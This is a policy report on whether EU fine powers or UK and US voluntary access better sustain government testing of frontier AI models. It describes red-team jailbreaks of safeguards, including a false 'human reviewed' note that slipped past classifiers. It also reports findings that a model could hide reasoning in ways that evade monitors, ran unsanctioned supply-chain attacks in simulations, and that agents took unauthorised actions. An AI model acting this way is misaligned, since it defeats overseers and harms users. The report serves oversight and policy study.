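# Fines and voluntary access: which is the more durable check on AI developers?

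## What are fine authority and voluntary access, and what would make a check durable?

Governments use voluntary access and fine authority to examine the advanced AI models that private companies build. With voluntary access, a company agrees to let government testers use a model and can withdraw that access without legal penalty. Fine authority is a regulator's legal power to fine a company without first winning a court case. Compelled access is access that a company must grant when a regulator lawfully demands it. A court order could enforce compelled access without fines, but European Union law backs it with fines. Britain and the United States rely on voluntary access. The EU has had fine authority over the makers of general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026.

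### What testers do, and why they need the developer's help

A frontier developer is a company that trains models at the leading edge of what AI can do, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. The EU's AI Act, which authorizes the fines, instead refers to "general-purpose AI models", meaning models that can do many different tasks. Its strictest duties apply to those "with systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, whose harms could spread widely. According to guidance from the European Commission, the EU's executive, the rules apply to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it has its headquarters.

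An evaluation is structured testing of what a model can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold. Testers might give a model hacking tasks and count how many it completes, or spend a week trying to talk it out of its refusals. Many models now work as agents, which take actions on a computer by themselves, so testers also watch what they do during a task. Over four days in July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) made 122 runs of cybersecurity tests and recorded 19 actions that nobody had authorised, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. Pre-release testing is evaluation by outsiders before the developer offers a model to customers. It is attractive because the developer can still fix the model or hold it back.

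Anyone with a credit card can run some of these tests on a model that is already on sale. Before release there is no account to buy, so an outsider depends on the developer to open one. Even with an account, the tester can only send questions and read the answers, which *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) calls black-box access. With grey-box access, the tester also sees some of what happens inside the model. White-box access covers everything, including the training data, the developer's internal documents and the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model, so developers are nervous about sharing them. The paper, which Google funded, lists model theft as one of seven security risks.

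Safeguards are another reason testers need help. If a model refuses to explain how to culture a dangerous pathogen, the tester can't tell whether it could do so without its safeguards. A malicious user who later gets round them will find out. Testers therefore ask for a "helpful-only" version, one without the training that makes a model refuse, and for the power to switch off the filters that screen questions and answers. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) adds that a full assessment is also likely to need the model's written-out reasoning and saved copies of the model from earlier in training. It puts the time needed at 20 business days or more for most of the serious risks. Testers with only black-box access, little information and a few days will probably find only the obvious weaknesses.

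### AISI, CAISI and the AI Office

The AI Security Institute is a research body inside the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, with more than 100 technical staff. It tests models that developers agree to show it, and it tested 30 between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues. It has no regulatory power, and its researchers don't learn how companies train their top models, The Star reported in *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

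The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. It evaluates models under voluntary agreements, and by May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that remained unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Nothing in its published mandate lets it demand a model or fine a developer. (It now has an extra S. In September 2026, as Leong (2026) reported in *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence*, a presidential order changed the government's term for AI, and CAISI became CAISSI. Most of its published work carries the older name.)

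The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, has more than 125 staff, according to the European Commission's *European AI Office*. It may demand documents, evaluate models and call for corrections. If a developer refuses, the Commission may fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Article 92*, a section of the AI Act, requires the office to consult a board of EU member states before evaluating a model. It allows evaluations only to fill a gap in the information a developer has supplied or to investigate a systemic risk.

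### From Bletchley to the first fining powers

Government testing of frontier models dates from 2023. That July the White House agreed on voluntary commitments with leading developers, and later that year the governments that met at Bletchley Park declared that evaluations should be a key part of governing AI. Britain and the United States each set up an institute to do the testing. The American institute began partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, the year the EU passed the AI Act. American and European policy then diverged. In January 2025 a new US administration revoked its predecessor's federal safety requirements, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) records, and in June it re-established its institute as CAISI. Testing continued, and in May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios, in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing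 as White House pivots toward safety*, called this a sharp change from the White House's earlier approach. A month later the president told agencies to design a voluntary scheme giving the government up to 30 days with certain models before wider release. *Executive Order 14409* (2026), published in the Federal Register, expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing. In Europe, duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could investigate and fine only from 2 August 2026, as Soares (2026) explained in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

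### Four tests of durability

A durable check is outside scrutiny that continues when the developer, its competitors or a government would prefer it to stop. Such a check can fail in four main ways, and each gives a test of durability.

1. Does the check survive a developer's change of mind? Companies get new executives, new lawyers and new worries about secrecy. In September 2026 Anthropic released a model, Mythos 5.1, without giving AISI its usual look beforehand, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.
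2. Does it survive pressure from another government? Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are all American, and CAISI's mandate includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", in the words of NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. A European fine on an American company is an obvious candidate for that description.
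3. Does it survive a competitive race? Every week that a finished model spends with outside testers is a week in which a rival can get to market first. The American research institute RAND, studying how AI companies protect their systems, set competitive pressures against the voluntary security commitments that some of them had made.
4. Does it survive neglect or weakening by its own government? Ministers can cut a budget, amend a law or leave a power in the drawer. The US requirements that went in January 2025 were less than two years old. EU negotiators agreed amendments to the AI Act in May 2026, three months before the Commission could fine anyone under its rules for general-purpose models.

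Voluntary access looks weak on the change-of-mind test because developers are free to leave. They might still stay for years out of self-interest, since they get expert security work out of the arrangement. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* gives helping developers strengthen their own systems as one of the two purposes of its collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI. Fine authority should do better when a developer changes its mind, because leaving can bring a fine. But it looks more exposed to neglect at home, because it needs an official who is willing to impose the fine and a government that will put up with the row afterwards.

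### Durability and depth

Depth is how much a check reveals, and a check can have either depth or durability without the other. A law that entitled a regulator to a two-page summary of every new model might last for decades and reveal almost nothing. A developer on good terms with a testing body might hand over an unreleased model with its safeguards off, then decline to do so the next year.

CAISI's agreements have some of that second kind of depth. NIST reports that developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. AISI's position is more mixed because it has priority access to top models but, according to The Star, no information about their training.

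The EU's rules go further on paper. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the Commission to demand access to a model's source code, its weights and the machines that run it, up to every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission may also require the developer to stop logging what the Commission's testers do. But the access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, and weights are useful only to people who know how to work with them. This depth of access remains potential until the Commission demands it and its testers use it.

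### Three duties that are easy to confuse

Much of the confusion about the AI Act comes from treating three separate duties as one.

The Act requires developers to evaluate their models with systemic risk, in particular before first putting them on the market. These evaluations include adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. According to *Recital 114*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, the testing may be internal or independent, so a company could do much of it with its own staff. Developers that sign the Code of Practice, an EU document that sets out one way to meet the Act's duties, take on more detailed expectations about outside testers.

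Giving government testers access to a model is a different duty, and in the EU it arises when the Commission asks. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner in charge of digital policy, said before the powers took effect that "requests for information and, where necessary, access to models will become mandatory" (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). This means that developers must comply with such requests, not that the EU now inspects every frontier model.

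Under Article 92, the AI Office "may conduct evaluations", but it doesn't have to. Every developer could obey the Act for years without any EU official testing a model. Britain has roughly the opposite arrangement, with an institute dedicated to testing models but no law requiring anyone to provide them.

### The case for each side

Supporters of voluntary access can point out that AISI had assessed 30 models and CAISI had finished more than 40 evaluations before the Commission had the power to demand access to a single model. A developer that trusts its testers can show them unfinished work and discuss its weak points frankly, but it may become more guarded once anything it shares could support a fine. Agreements are also quicker to rewrite than statutes, which matters when models change every few months. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, has defended the voluntary system, though eWeek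 reports that he has declined to rule out legislation.

The argument for fine authority is that a company free to withdraw from testing has the strongest reason to do so when a test seems likely to find something that would delay a launch. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* points out that companies also design the voluntary commitments of recent years, define the risks and choose the criteria, and it rates the result as failing on accountability. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, made a similar complaint about the UK's system in July 2026. According to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026), the group credited AISI with world-class technical capacity but found it reliant on companies' cooperation and disconnected from any regulator that could act on its findings. The group wants a UK regulator that can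 compel access for testing, set conditions for a model's release and intervene when harm comes to light.

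## How well has voluntary access held up?

From 2023 until the summer of 2026, voluntary access gave government testers much of what they asked for. Developers showed them unreleased models and unfinished safeguards, the testers broke the safeguards, and the developers fixed many of the flaws. In September 2026, the White House asked two American companies to withhold new models from Britain's testers, and it took at least 17 days and lobbying by a British minister to undo the request.

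### What the testers got

OpenAI's work with AISI in 2025 is probably the best-documented case. That May, AISI began attacking the safeguards OpenAI was building to stop GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent from helping anyone misuse biology. Neither product had been released yet, and ChatGPT Agent would be able to operate a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers received prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models with some guardrails removed, and the company's internal policy on biological misuse. OpenAI also let them read the reasoning of its safety monitors, which are separate models that check conversations for misuse, and switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. A real attacker would have had none of this help and would have needed much longer to find the weak points that AISI could reach.

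AISI would break a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and AISI would try again, with the two teams meeting roughly once a week. AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. In response to some, OpenAI changed the product. For others, it changed how it enforced its policies or retrained its classifiers, the programs that flag dangerous questions and answers. AISI was looking especially for universal jailbreaks, single methods that defeat a model's safeguards across many harmful requests. By the end, it needed sophisticated techniques to find one, and its attempts set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned real attackers before they succeeded.

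CAISI's best-known result came that July, also with ChatGPT Agent. It found two flaws that could have let an attacker take over the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI at first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless. It then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacked the agent itself, and the combined attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Although CAISI had seen the agent early, it attacked the version that had already been released to customers.

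Before releasing Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, Anthropic let US CAISI and UK AISI test several early versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters it uses to catch jailbreaks. The institutes received models ranging from unprotected to fully protected and could see the score the filters gave each attempt, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). They found that a harmful request could get past the early filters if it included a note falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed it, and Anthropic patched this flaw. Another attack disguised a harmful conversation so well that Anthropic redesigned its safeguards, because a patch would have stopped only that version of the attack.

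Beaumont (2025), in *Our 2025 year in review*, reported that the AI Security Institute (AISI) had found dozens of vulnerabilities in its biological work with the two companies. Beaumont was AISI's director at the time, but the companies give similar accounts. Safeguards also got harder to beat. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared two models released six months apart and found that, for certain kinds of request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one as the other. Even so, AISI found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. The improvement was not due to government testers alone. OpenAI's three campaigns to test its biological safeguards took more than 5,000 hours, and other outside partners helped.

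In 2026, voluntary access extended to some of the most sensitive models yet. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April but withheld it from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. The Star reported that AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing, and that it published its findings six days after the announcement. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which takes a skilled human about 20 hours. It succeeded in three of ten attempts.

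AISI also tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it on 3 September, and this time the results were unfavourable. Developers often oversee a model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. AISI estimated that Astra could solve maths problems with a time horizon of 30.9 minutes without writing out any reasoning, against 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. (The time horizon is the length of problem a model can solve half the time.) Astra also followed instructions about the content of its written reasoning in 93% of samples, up from 48%. AISI concluded that the model had abilities that could help it evade monitoring. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which OpenAI published with the model to describe its risks and tests, included these findings. An agreement with a developer can therefore lead to unfavourable findings about a product being published on the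 day it launches.

### Where the access ran thin

The same system card shows how limited the testing was. AISI ran short of time and couldn't complete its tests of Astra working as an agent, which would show whether the model's new abilities let it evade monitors in practice. AISI made no claim about how well humans could monitor the model overall. This launch had an especially strong case for a full set of outside tests, because Astra was, by OpenAI's own classification, the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability.

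Something similar had happened in the spring with GPT-5.5. AISI's testers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request they tried, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI updated its safeguards several times in response, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking whether the final version worked, and AISI had no right to demand another test.

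The companies and AISI wrote this record themselves. The companies chose which flaws to describe, and described them after fixing them. AISI wants to keep its partners, and shares much of its research only with certain companies and government agencies. The public cases therefore probably show the arrangement at its best. I trust them as evidence that deep cooperation is possible, but much less as evidence of how often it happens.

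AISI can do some of its work without developers' cooperation. In July 2026, AISI and CAISI jointly assessed the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its weights. AISI can also keep testing American models after launch. But it needs agreements to get earlier access, and to get the non-public tools and information that made the 2025 work so productive.

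### September 2026

On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners in Project Glasswing, an industry group it had formed around the original Mythos, without first giving AISI access. Comparable American organisations did get access. The Financial Times reported the omission about a week later. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) covered it on 9 September, along with British fears that Washington would become the only reviewer of frontier AI. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the Financial Times called it the first time AISI had missed a major model before launch.

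Anthropic gave no public reason for leaving AISI out. Its launch announcement said that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that the company was working with the US government to widen access. The British government avoided criticising Anthropic and pointed out that AISI had tested Astra only the week before. The EU's cybersecurity agency didn't have the new model, Mythos 5.1, either. It began testing the previous version, Mythos 5, that same week after months of talks.

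On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A British official confirmed the report the next day. A senior US official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received them, and that it felt entitled to go first "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). OpenAI and Anthropic declined to comment.

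The White House then changed its mind. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give AISI early access without offending the administration. The next day Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, confirmed that pre-release testing would continue. The Telegraph said he had lobbied for the reversal. Narayan said he was "very confident" that Britain would be able to test the latest models. But *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reported that when Bloomberg asked him whether the deal would last, he replied that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

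Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, put the interruption at 17 days, counting from the first press report of the White House's request to the first report of its reversal. The interruption was probably longer than this usual figure, because the White House must have made the request before Politico heard about it, and AISI had already missed Mythos 5.1, which came out 40 days before the reversal.

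In the meantime, on 28 September, AISI published a finding that Astra, in simulations, carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. (A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people will install.) Customers had been using Astra for more than three weeks by then, so the finding came too late to affect the launch.

### Did Anthropic choose, or did Washington?

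A tester waiting for a model sees the same thing whether the developer has decided to stop cooperating or a government has asked it to stop, but the cause matters when judging voluntary access. If Anthropic had simply lost interest in AISI, the arrangement would have failed because the developer was free to leave. If Anthropic was following Washington's wishes, the weakness was its exposure to its home government.

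For the late-September models, the cause seems fairly clear, because a British official confirmed that the White House had asked. The cause is less clear for Mythos 5.1. The US official told Politico that putting American review first had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out", which would include Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's remark about working with the US government to expand access also suggests that the policy applied. But Anthropic has never publicly said that the government told it to leave AISI out. OpenAI gave AISI Astra at almost the same time, so either the policy was less strict than the official suggested or the Americans had already finished reviewing Astra.

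Anthropic was most likely deferring to Washington, perhaps without needing a formal request for that launch. It might also have preferred not to invite AISI back after being embarrassed in August, when AISI reported that agents running on Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions during its tests. I don't find this very persuasive, because the same tests had embarrassed OpenAI, which still handed over its next model.

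Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British policy organisation, expects more of this. He argues that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, so a British-led network of testing bodies can look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. He called any UK strategy that relies on AISI beyond the next two years "unserious". Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, was more worried about safety. He noted that AISI has more capacity than CAISI, so a rule that puts American review first makes the bigger tester wait for the smaller one. AISI has £360 million in government funding, though that isn't an annual budget, while CAISI was to receive about $10 million in 2026.

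### How voluntary was access in the United States?

The American system is also formally voluntary. When CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, it also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, which Axios described as updated memoranda of understanding. A memorandum of understanding records what both sides intend to do and usually isn't legally binding. However, these agreements came two months after the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which effectively blacklisted it, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). The White House was also considering a formal role for the government in vetting every new model.

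The voluntary scheme that the president ordered on 2 June was milder than that, after weeks of infighting over how much the government should be able to require. But events soon overtook it:

- In mid-June the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive that barred Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic suspended both for all users. The government cited a risk that someone could jailbreak them, which Anthropic played down as potentially narrow.
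- About two weeks later the White House asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small set of partners that the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* called this the first time that the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. OpenAI agreed.
- In July the government lifted its controls on Fable 5. Anthropic had tightened its safeguards and offered the government more early access in order to settle the matter, ITPro reported.
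- Later that month CNBC reported that the lists of partners allowed to use the two companies' most capable models would now need government approval. A White House official replied that participation was "voluntary" and that the government did not approve releases, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*.

When OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6, its executives said that no voluntary framework existed yet, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*. The White House completed one at the start of August. It tests whether a model can carry out cyberattacks, and Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, described it as an invitation that companies could decline. It covers only closed models, whose developers do not release the weights. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models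 before release* (2026) found it unclear whether the White House would ever publish the details or how it would enforce the process. On 9 October the president's AI task force went further and said that developers must report security incidents involving their models.

CAISI's agreements were voluntary in that a developer could leave them without legal penalty. But the Commerce Department could cut off foreign customers' access to a company's best products, as it had just done with its directive against Anthropic, so it didn't need to make an explicit threat. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told his staff that limited release was "not our preferred long term model", but the company went along with it. He had discussed GPT-5.6 that week with Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary.

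OpenAI, however, seems to have shown officials its model willingly. It had been working with the government on GPT-5.6 since before the directive, and officials had already been able to preview what the model could do. A source told Axios that the government stepped in because the model was about as capable as Mythos, and that officials hadn't become more heavy-handed in general. The pressure on OpenAI seems to have been over who else could have the model. Anthropic, by contrast, offered more access while trying to get out from under a legal restriction, which is hard to call voluntary.

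A developer that fears an export ban is less likely to stop cooperating with CAISI, so American access is more durable than the agreements alone would make it. But this pressure depended on officials' discretion rather than on a published standard, and in September the same officials turned it against others who scrutinize AI developers.

### How well do companies keep other promises?

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on the eight commitments that the White House first negotiated in 2023. They used a detailed scoring guide and based scores on what each company had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

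A company that scored zero on securing its model weights may still have good security and not disclose it, which is sometimes sensible. The commitments covered far more than letting governments test models, so the scores don't measure how reliable access agreements are. They do suggest that companies treat their promises very differently. Agreements with AISI and CAISI may have held up better partly because testers there are expecting the model and will notice if it doesn't arrive.

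### The four tests

Voluntary access has survived changes of government surprisingly well. Rishi Sunak set up AISI in 2023, and it has continued under two more prime ministers, Keir Starmer and Andy Burnham, despite a change of governing party. In the United States, testing continued under an administration that had scrapped its predecessor's safety requirements, and more companies joined. But the purpose narrowed, and the August framework is about hacking and contains little about other concerns, such as manipulation of users.

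Leading developers have a decent record of maintaining voluntary access. None of those covered here dropped a tester purely on its own initiative, except possibly in the case of Mythos 5.1, and several deepened their agreements. But the findings described above led to repairs without stopping a launch, so the public record doesn't show whether a developer would keep giving testers access if a test threatened to delay one.

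Competition seems to have weakened the testing without ending it. AISI kept its access to Astra but didn't have enough time to finish testing it, and it couldn't check the last fix to GPT-5.5. OpenAI didn't explain the shortage of time, so blaming competition is partly guesswork, though the pressure is certainly real. Kimi K3 matched or beat Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark in July, and David Sacks, who used to run AI policy at the White House, warned that America would lose the AI race if it slowed itself down with rules. A shortened test is also much easier to overlook than a missing one.

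Voluntary access failed under pressure from another government. The White House interrupted AISI's work without a law or even a formal order, by making a request to two companies that had recently seen how much a dispute with Washington could hurt them. Critics such as the campaigner Ed Newton-Rex took the Mythos 5.1 episode as proof that testing should be mandatory. A British law would at least have given the companies a reason to refuse the White House, though it might also have left them facing opposite demands from two governments. Without such a law, AISI had no legal claim to the models, and Britain regained access by persuading Washington.

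## What can the European Union compel, and what does refusal cost?

The European Commission can demand documents about any general-purpose AI model on the EU market, as well as access to the model itself. It can also ask the developer to change or withdraw the model. It can fine a developer that refuses, but the AI Act doesn't clearly let it add a penalty for each day of refusal. These powers apply mainly to models already on the market, whereas AISI and CAISI often test models before release.

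### What developers must do before anyone asks

*Article 55*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of part of the AI Act, lists four duties that apply to developers of models with systemic risk even without a request from the Commission. They must evaluate their models by methods that reflect the state of the art, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from attack. The Commission can fine a developer that neglects any of these duties, even one that answers every request it receives.

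The commitment to use outside evaluators comes from the Code of Practice, which Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed and Meta hasn't. A developer that doesn't sign must show the Commission that it meets Article 55 by other adequate means. Christoph (2026) adds in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that such a developer can expect more requests for information than signatories get.

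The Code's safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), commits signatories to using qualified outside evaluators as well as their own staff. These evaluators can't depend on the developer for money or management. Where the risk calls for it, the developer must give them access to the model's internal activity, its written reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards. The developer needs the evaluators' permission to store or analyse their test questions and the model's answers.

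A developer can skip outside evaluation under two exceptions. The first applies if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process or was on the market before the Code. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher on the relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially raise the risk, so a model that advances the frontier should rarely qualify. The second applies if the developer searched early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and failed to appoint any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. The second exception could become a significant loophole, because few outsiders can evaluate a frontier model properly.

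The Code's first draft gave the regulator a bigger role. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* quoted a passage that called for independent testing before deployment, "such as by the AI Office and appropriate third-party evaluators". The final rules on outside evaluation let the developer choose the evaluator and don't mention the AI Office as a tester.

By the time a signatory puts a model on the market, it must give the AI Office a Model Report that explains why the risks are acceptable and includes the results of all relevant evaluations, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each. If the office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company can submit the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it sends a shorter interim report without delay. It must normally update the report at least every six months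 for its most capable models. It must also keep giving outside evaluators free access after launch, and it can't retaliate against them for publishing their findings if they follow some basic rules.

The company must send the Model Report without redactions, except those that national security laws require. The White House's September 2026 request to keep new models from AISI wouldn't have justified redactions, because it was only a request. An American law or a binding export order might justify them.

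### From documents to the model

The European Commission has called technical dialogues with developers its "first tool of choice", and has said that its AI Office may turn to formal powers if dialogue isn't enough. Developers had been holding such talks with the office for a year before August 2026, and the Commission expected the talks to continue or intensify.

The formal route usually starts with *Article 91*, which lets the European Commission request the documentation the Act requires a developer to draw up, plus any other information it needs to judge whether the developer is complying. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline and the fines for a false or incomplete answer. The scientific panel, a group of independent experts that supports the AI Office, can ask the Commission to send a request on its behalf.

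These requests can cover records that are years old, because signatories of the Code must keep detailed descriptions of a model's architecture, evaluations and safety measures for at least 10 years after its release. But the records contain only what the developer noticed and wrote down, so even a complete and honest answer will leave out any dangerous ability that the developer's testers missed.

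Article 92 allows the AI Office to examine the model. When the office is checking compliance, it must first ask for documents. When it is investigating a systemic risk, perhaps after a formal alert from the scientific panel, it can examine the model without asking for documents first or showing that the developer has broken a rule. The office must consult the board of member states, but the European Commission's text of the article gives the board no veto. The request for access must state the reasons, set a deadline and refer to the fines for failing to provide access.

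### How deep the access can go

Article 92 describes access only briefly, mentioning application programming interfaces (APIs), through which one program sends requests to another, and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The European Commission set out the details in Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, adopted on 20 July. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), eight days after the Commission's powers began.

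Under the regulation, the Commission can demand several kinds of access beyond an API:

- **Weights.** With these, a tester could retrain the model to remove its safeguards and see what remains. The regulation doesn't settle whether testers may take a copy away or must work on the developer's premises.
- **Source code and hosting infrastructure.** These could show how the developer has connected its safeguards to the model, and whether the model under test is set up like the one that customers use.
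- **The system's internal state.** Testers may inspect and change it while they interact with the model. They could, for example, try to suppress the model's recognition that it is in a test and see whether its behaviour changes.
- **Internal access.** The regulation doesn't make even the access that the developer's employees have a ceiling.

The last item probably covers "helpful-only" versions of a model, though the regulation doesn't name them. A developer whose own staff use such a version would find it hard to argue that the Commission's testers can't use it.

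The regulation also guards against grudging compliance, such as granting access but making the model so slow that a proper evaluation would take months. The Commission's decision can set minimum requirements for speed and capacity, and the developer must remove technical or other constraints that would materially impede the evaluation. The developer must also meet the deadline in the decision, for which the regulation sets no minimum or maximum length.

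The Commission can stop a developer from logging the tests, but only as far as necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. A developer that could read the questions would learn which risks the Commission was investigating. It could then train its next model to pass those particular tests, or start preparing its legal defence before the testers had finished. Under a voluntary agreement, testers have to negotiate for the same privacy.

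The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation. An investigation into whether a model helps with cyberattacks might justify access to its weights, but a check on one missing piece of documentation almost certainly wouldn't. A developer that thinks a demand is excessive will probably argue first that the access doesn't suit the evaluation's purpose.

### Who does the testing

AI Office staff can run an evaluation, or the Commission can appoint independent experts to do it. The Commission can choose these experts through a public call, keep a standing list for later use, or directly appoint members of the scientific panel. It can also select experts under the general EU financial rules.

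When judging an expert's independence, the Commission must consider whether the expert shares ownership, management, staff or resources with any AI developer. It must also consider the expert's contracts with any developer, including the one under investigation, over at least the previous 12 months. A recent contract with OpenAI or Google counts against an expert but doesn't automatically exclude them. A strict ban would have ruled out many of the people who know how to test these models, though it might have been simpler.

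The developer can object to an expert in writing, but the Commission may end the appointment on that basis only if the objection proves "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert doesn't meet the Act's criteria. The Commission can also dismiss an expert who fails to protect the developer's secrets, or whose circumstances change in a way that casts serious doubt on their independence.

### Changing or withdrawing a model

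If the European Commission finds a problem, it can use *Article 93* to ask a developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Commission can fine a developer that doesn't comply. A developer can also offer commitments during a structured dialogue, and the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle cases by promising to change their behaviour.

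The article lets the Commission request compliance with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation and the appointment of an EU representative, but oddly doesn't mention Article 55, which covers systemic risk. The Commission can request risk-reducing measures only where an evaluation under Article 92 has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". A developer that blocked the evaluation would therefore also prevent the Commission from requesting those measures in the usual way. The Commission could still fine the developer for breaching Article 55, or ask it to restrict or withdraw the model, since neither requires a completed evaluation. But asking a company to withdraw its main product is a drastic way to get one safeguard improved.

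Under the Implementing Regulation, the Commission can act faster where there is an urgent risk of serious damage, for instance to health. It can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, and needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning evidence that appears at first sight to show one. Such an order can stop a developer from making a model available.

Of the EU's powers, interim bans come closest to letting the Commission block a launch, but they may also be the most open to challenge. The regulation rests on Articles 92 and 101, which authorise the Commission to set out detailed arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings over fines, but neither article mentions interim bans. A developer that received one could ask the EU's Court of Justice whether the Commission had exceeded its authority.

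### What refusal costs

Under *Article 101* of the Act, the European Commission can fine developers for four kinds of intentional or negligent conduct: breaking the relevant rules of the Act, failing to answer a request for information properly, ignoring a request for measures, and refusing access to a model for an evaluation (point (d)). For all four, the maximum fine is 3% of the developer's total worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

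Christoph gives a lower maximum fine, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for withholding information or access. This is wrong because the text of Article 101 has no lower tier. The figures probably come from Article 99, which sets a smaller fine for misleading the authorities about other AI products.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €400 million, 3% would be €12 million, so the maximum is €15 million, or 3.75% of turnover. Above a turnover of €500 million, the 3% limit is the higher one, so the maximum rises with turnover. It is €900 million for a developer with a turnover of €30 billion and, according to Christoph, more than €9 billion for Google's parent, Alphabet.

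Basing the maximum fine on the preceding year's turnover favours fast-growing companies. If a developer's sales have tripled since then, the maximum equals only 1% of its current sales. A young company with a powerful model, rich investors and hardly any revenue would face at most €15 million.

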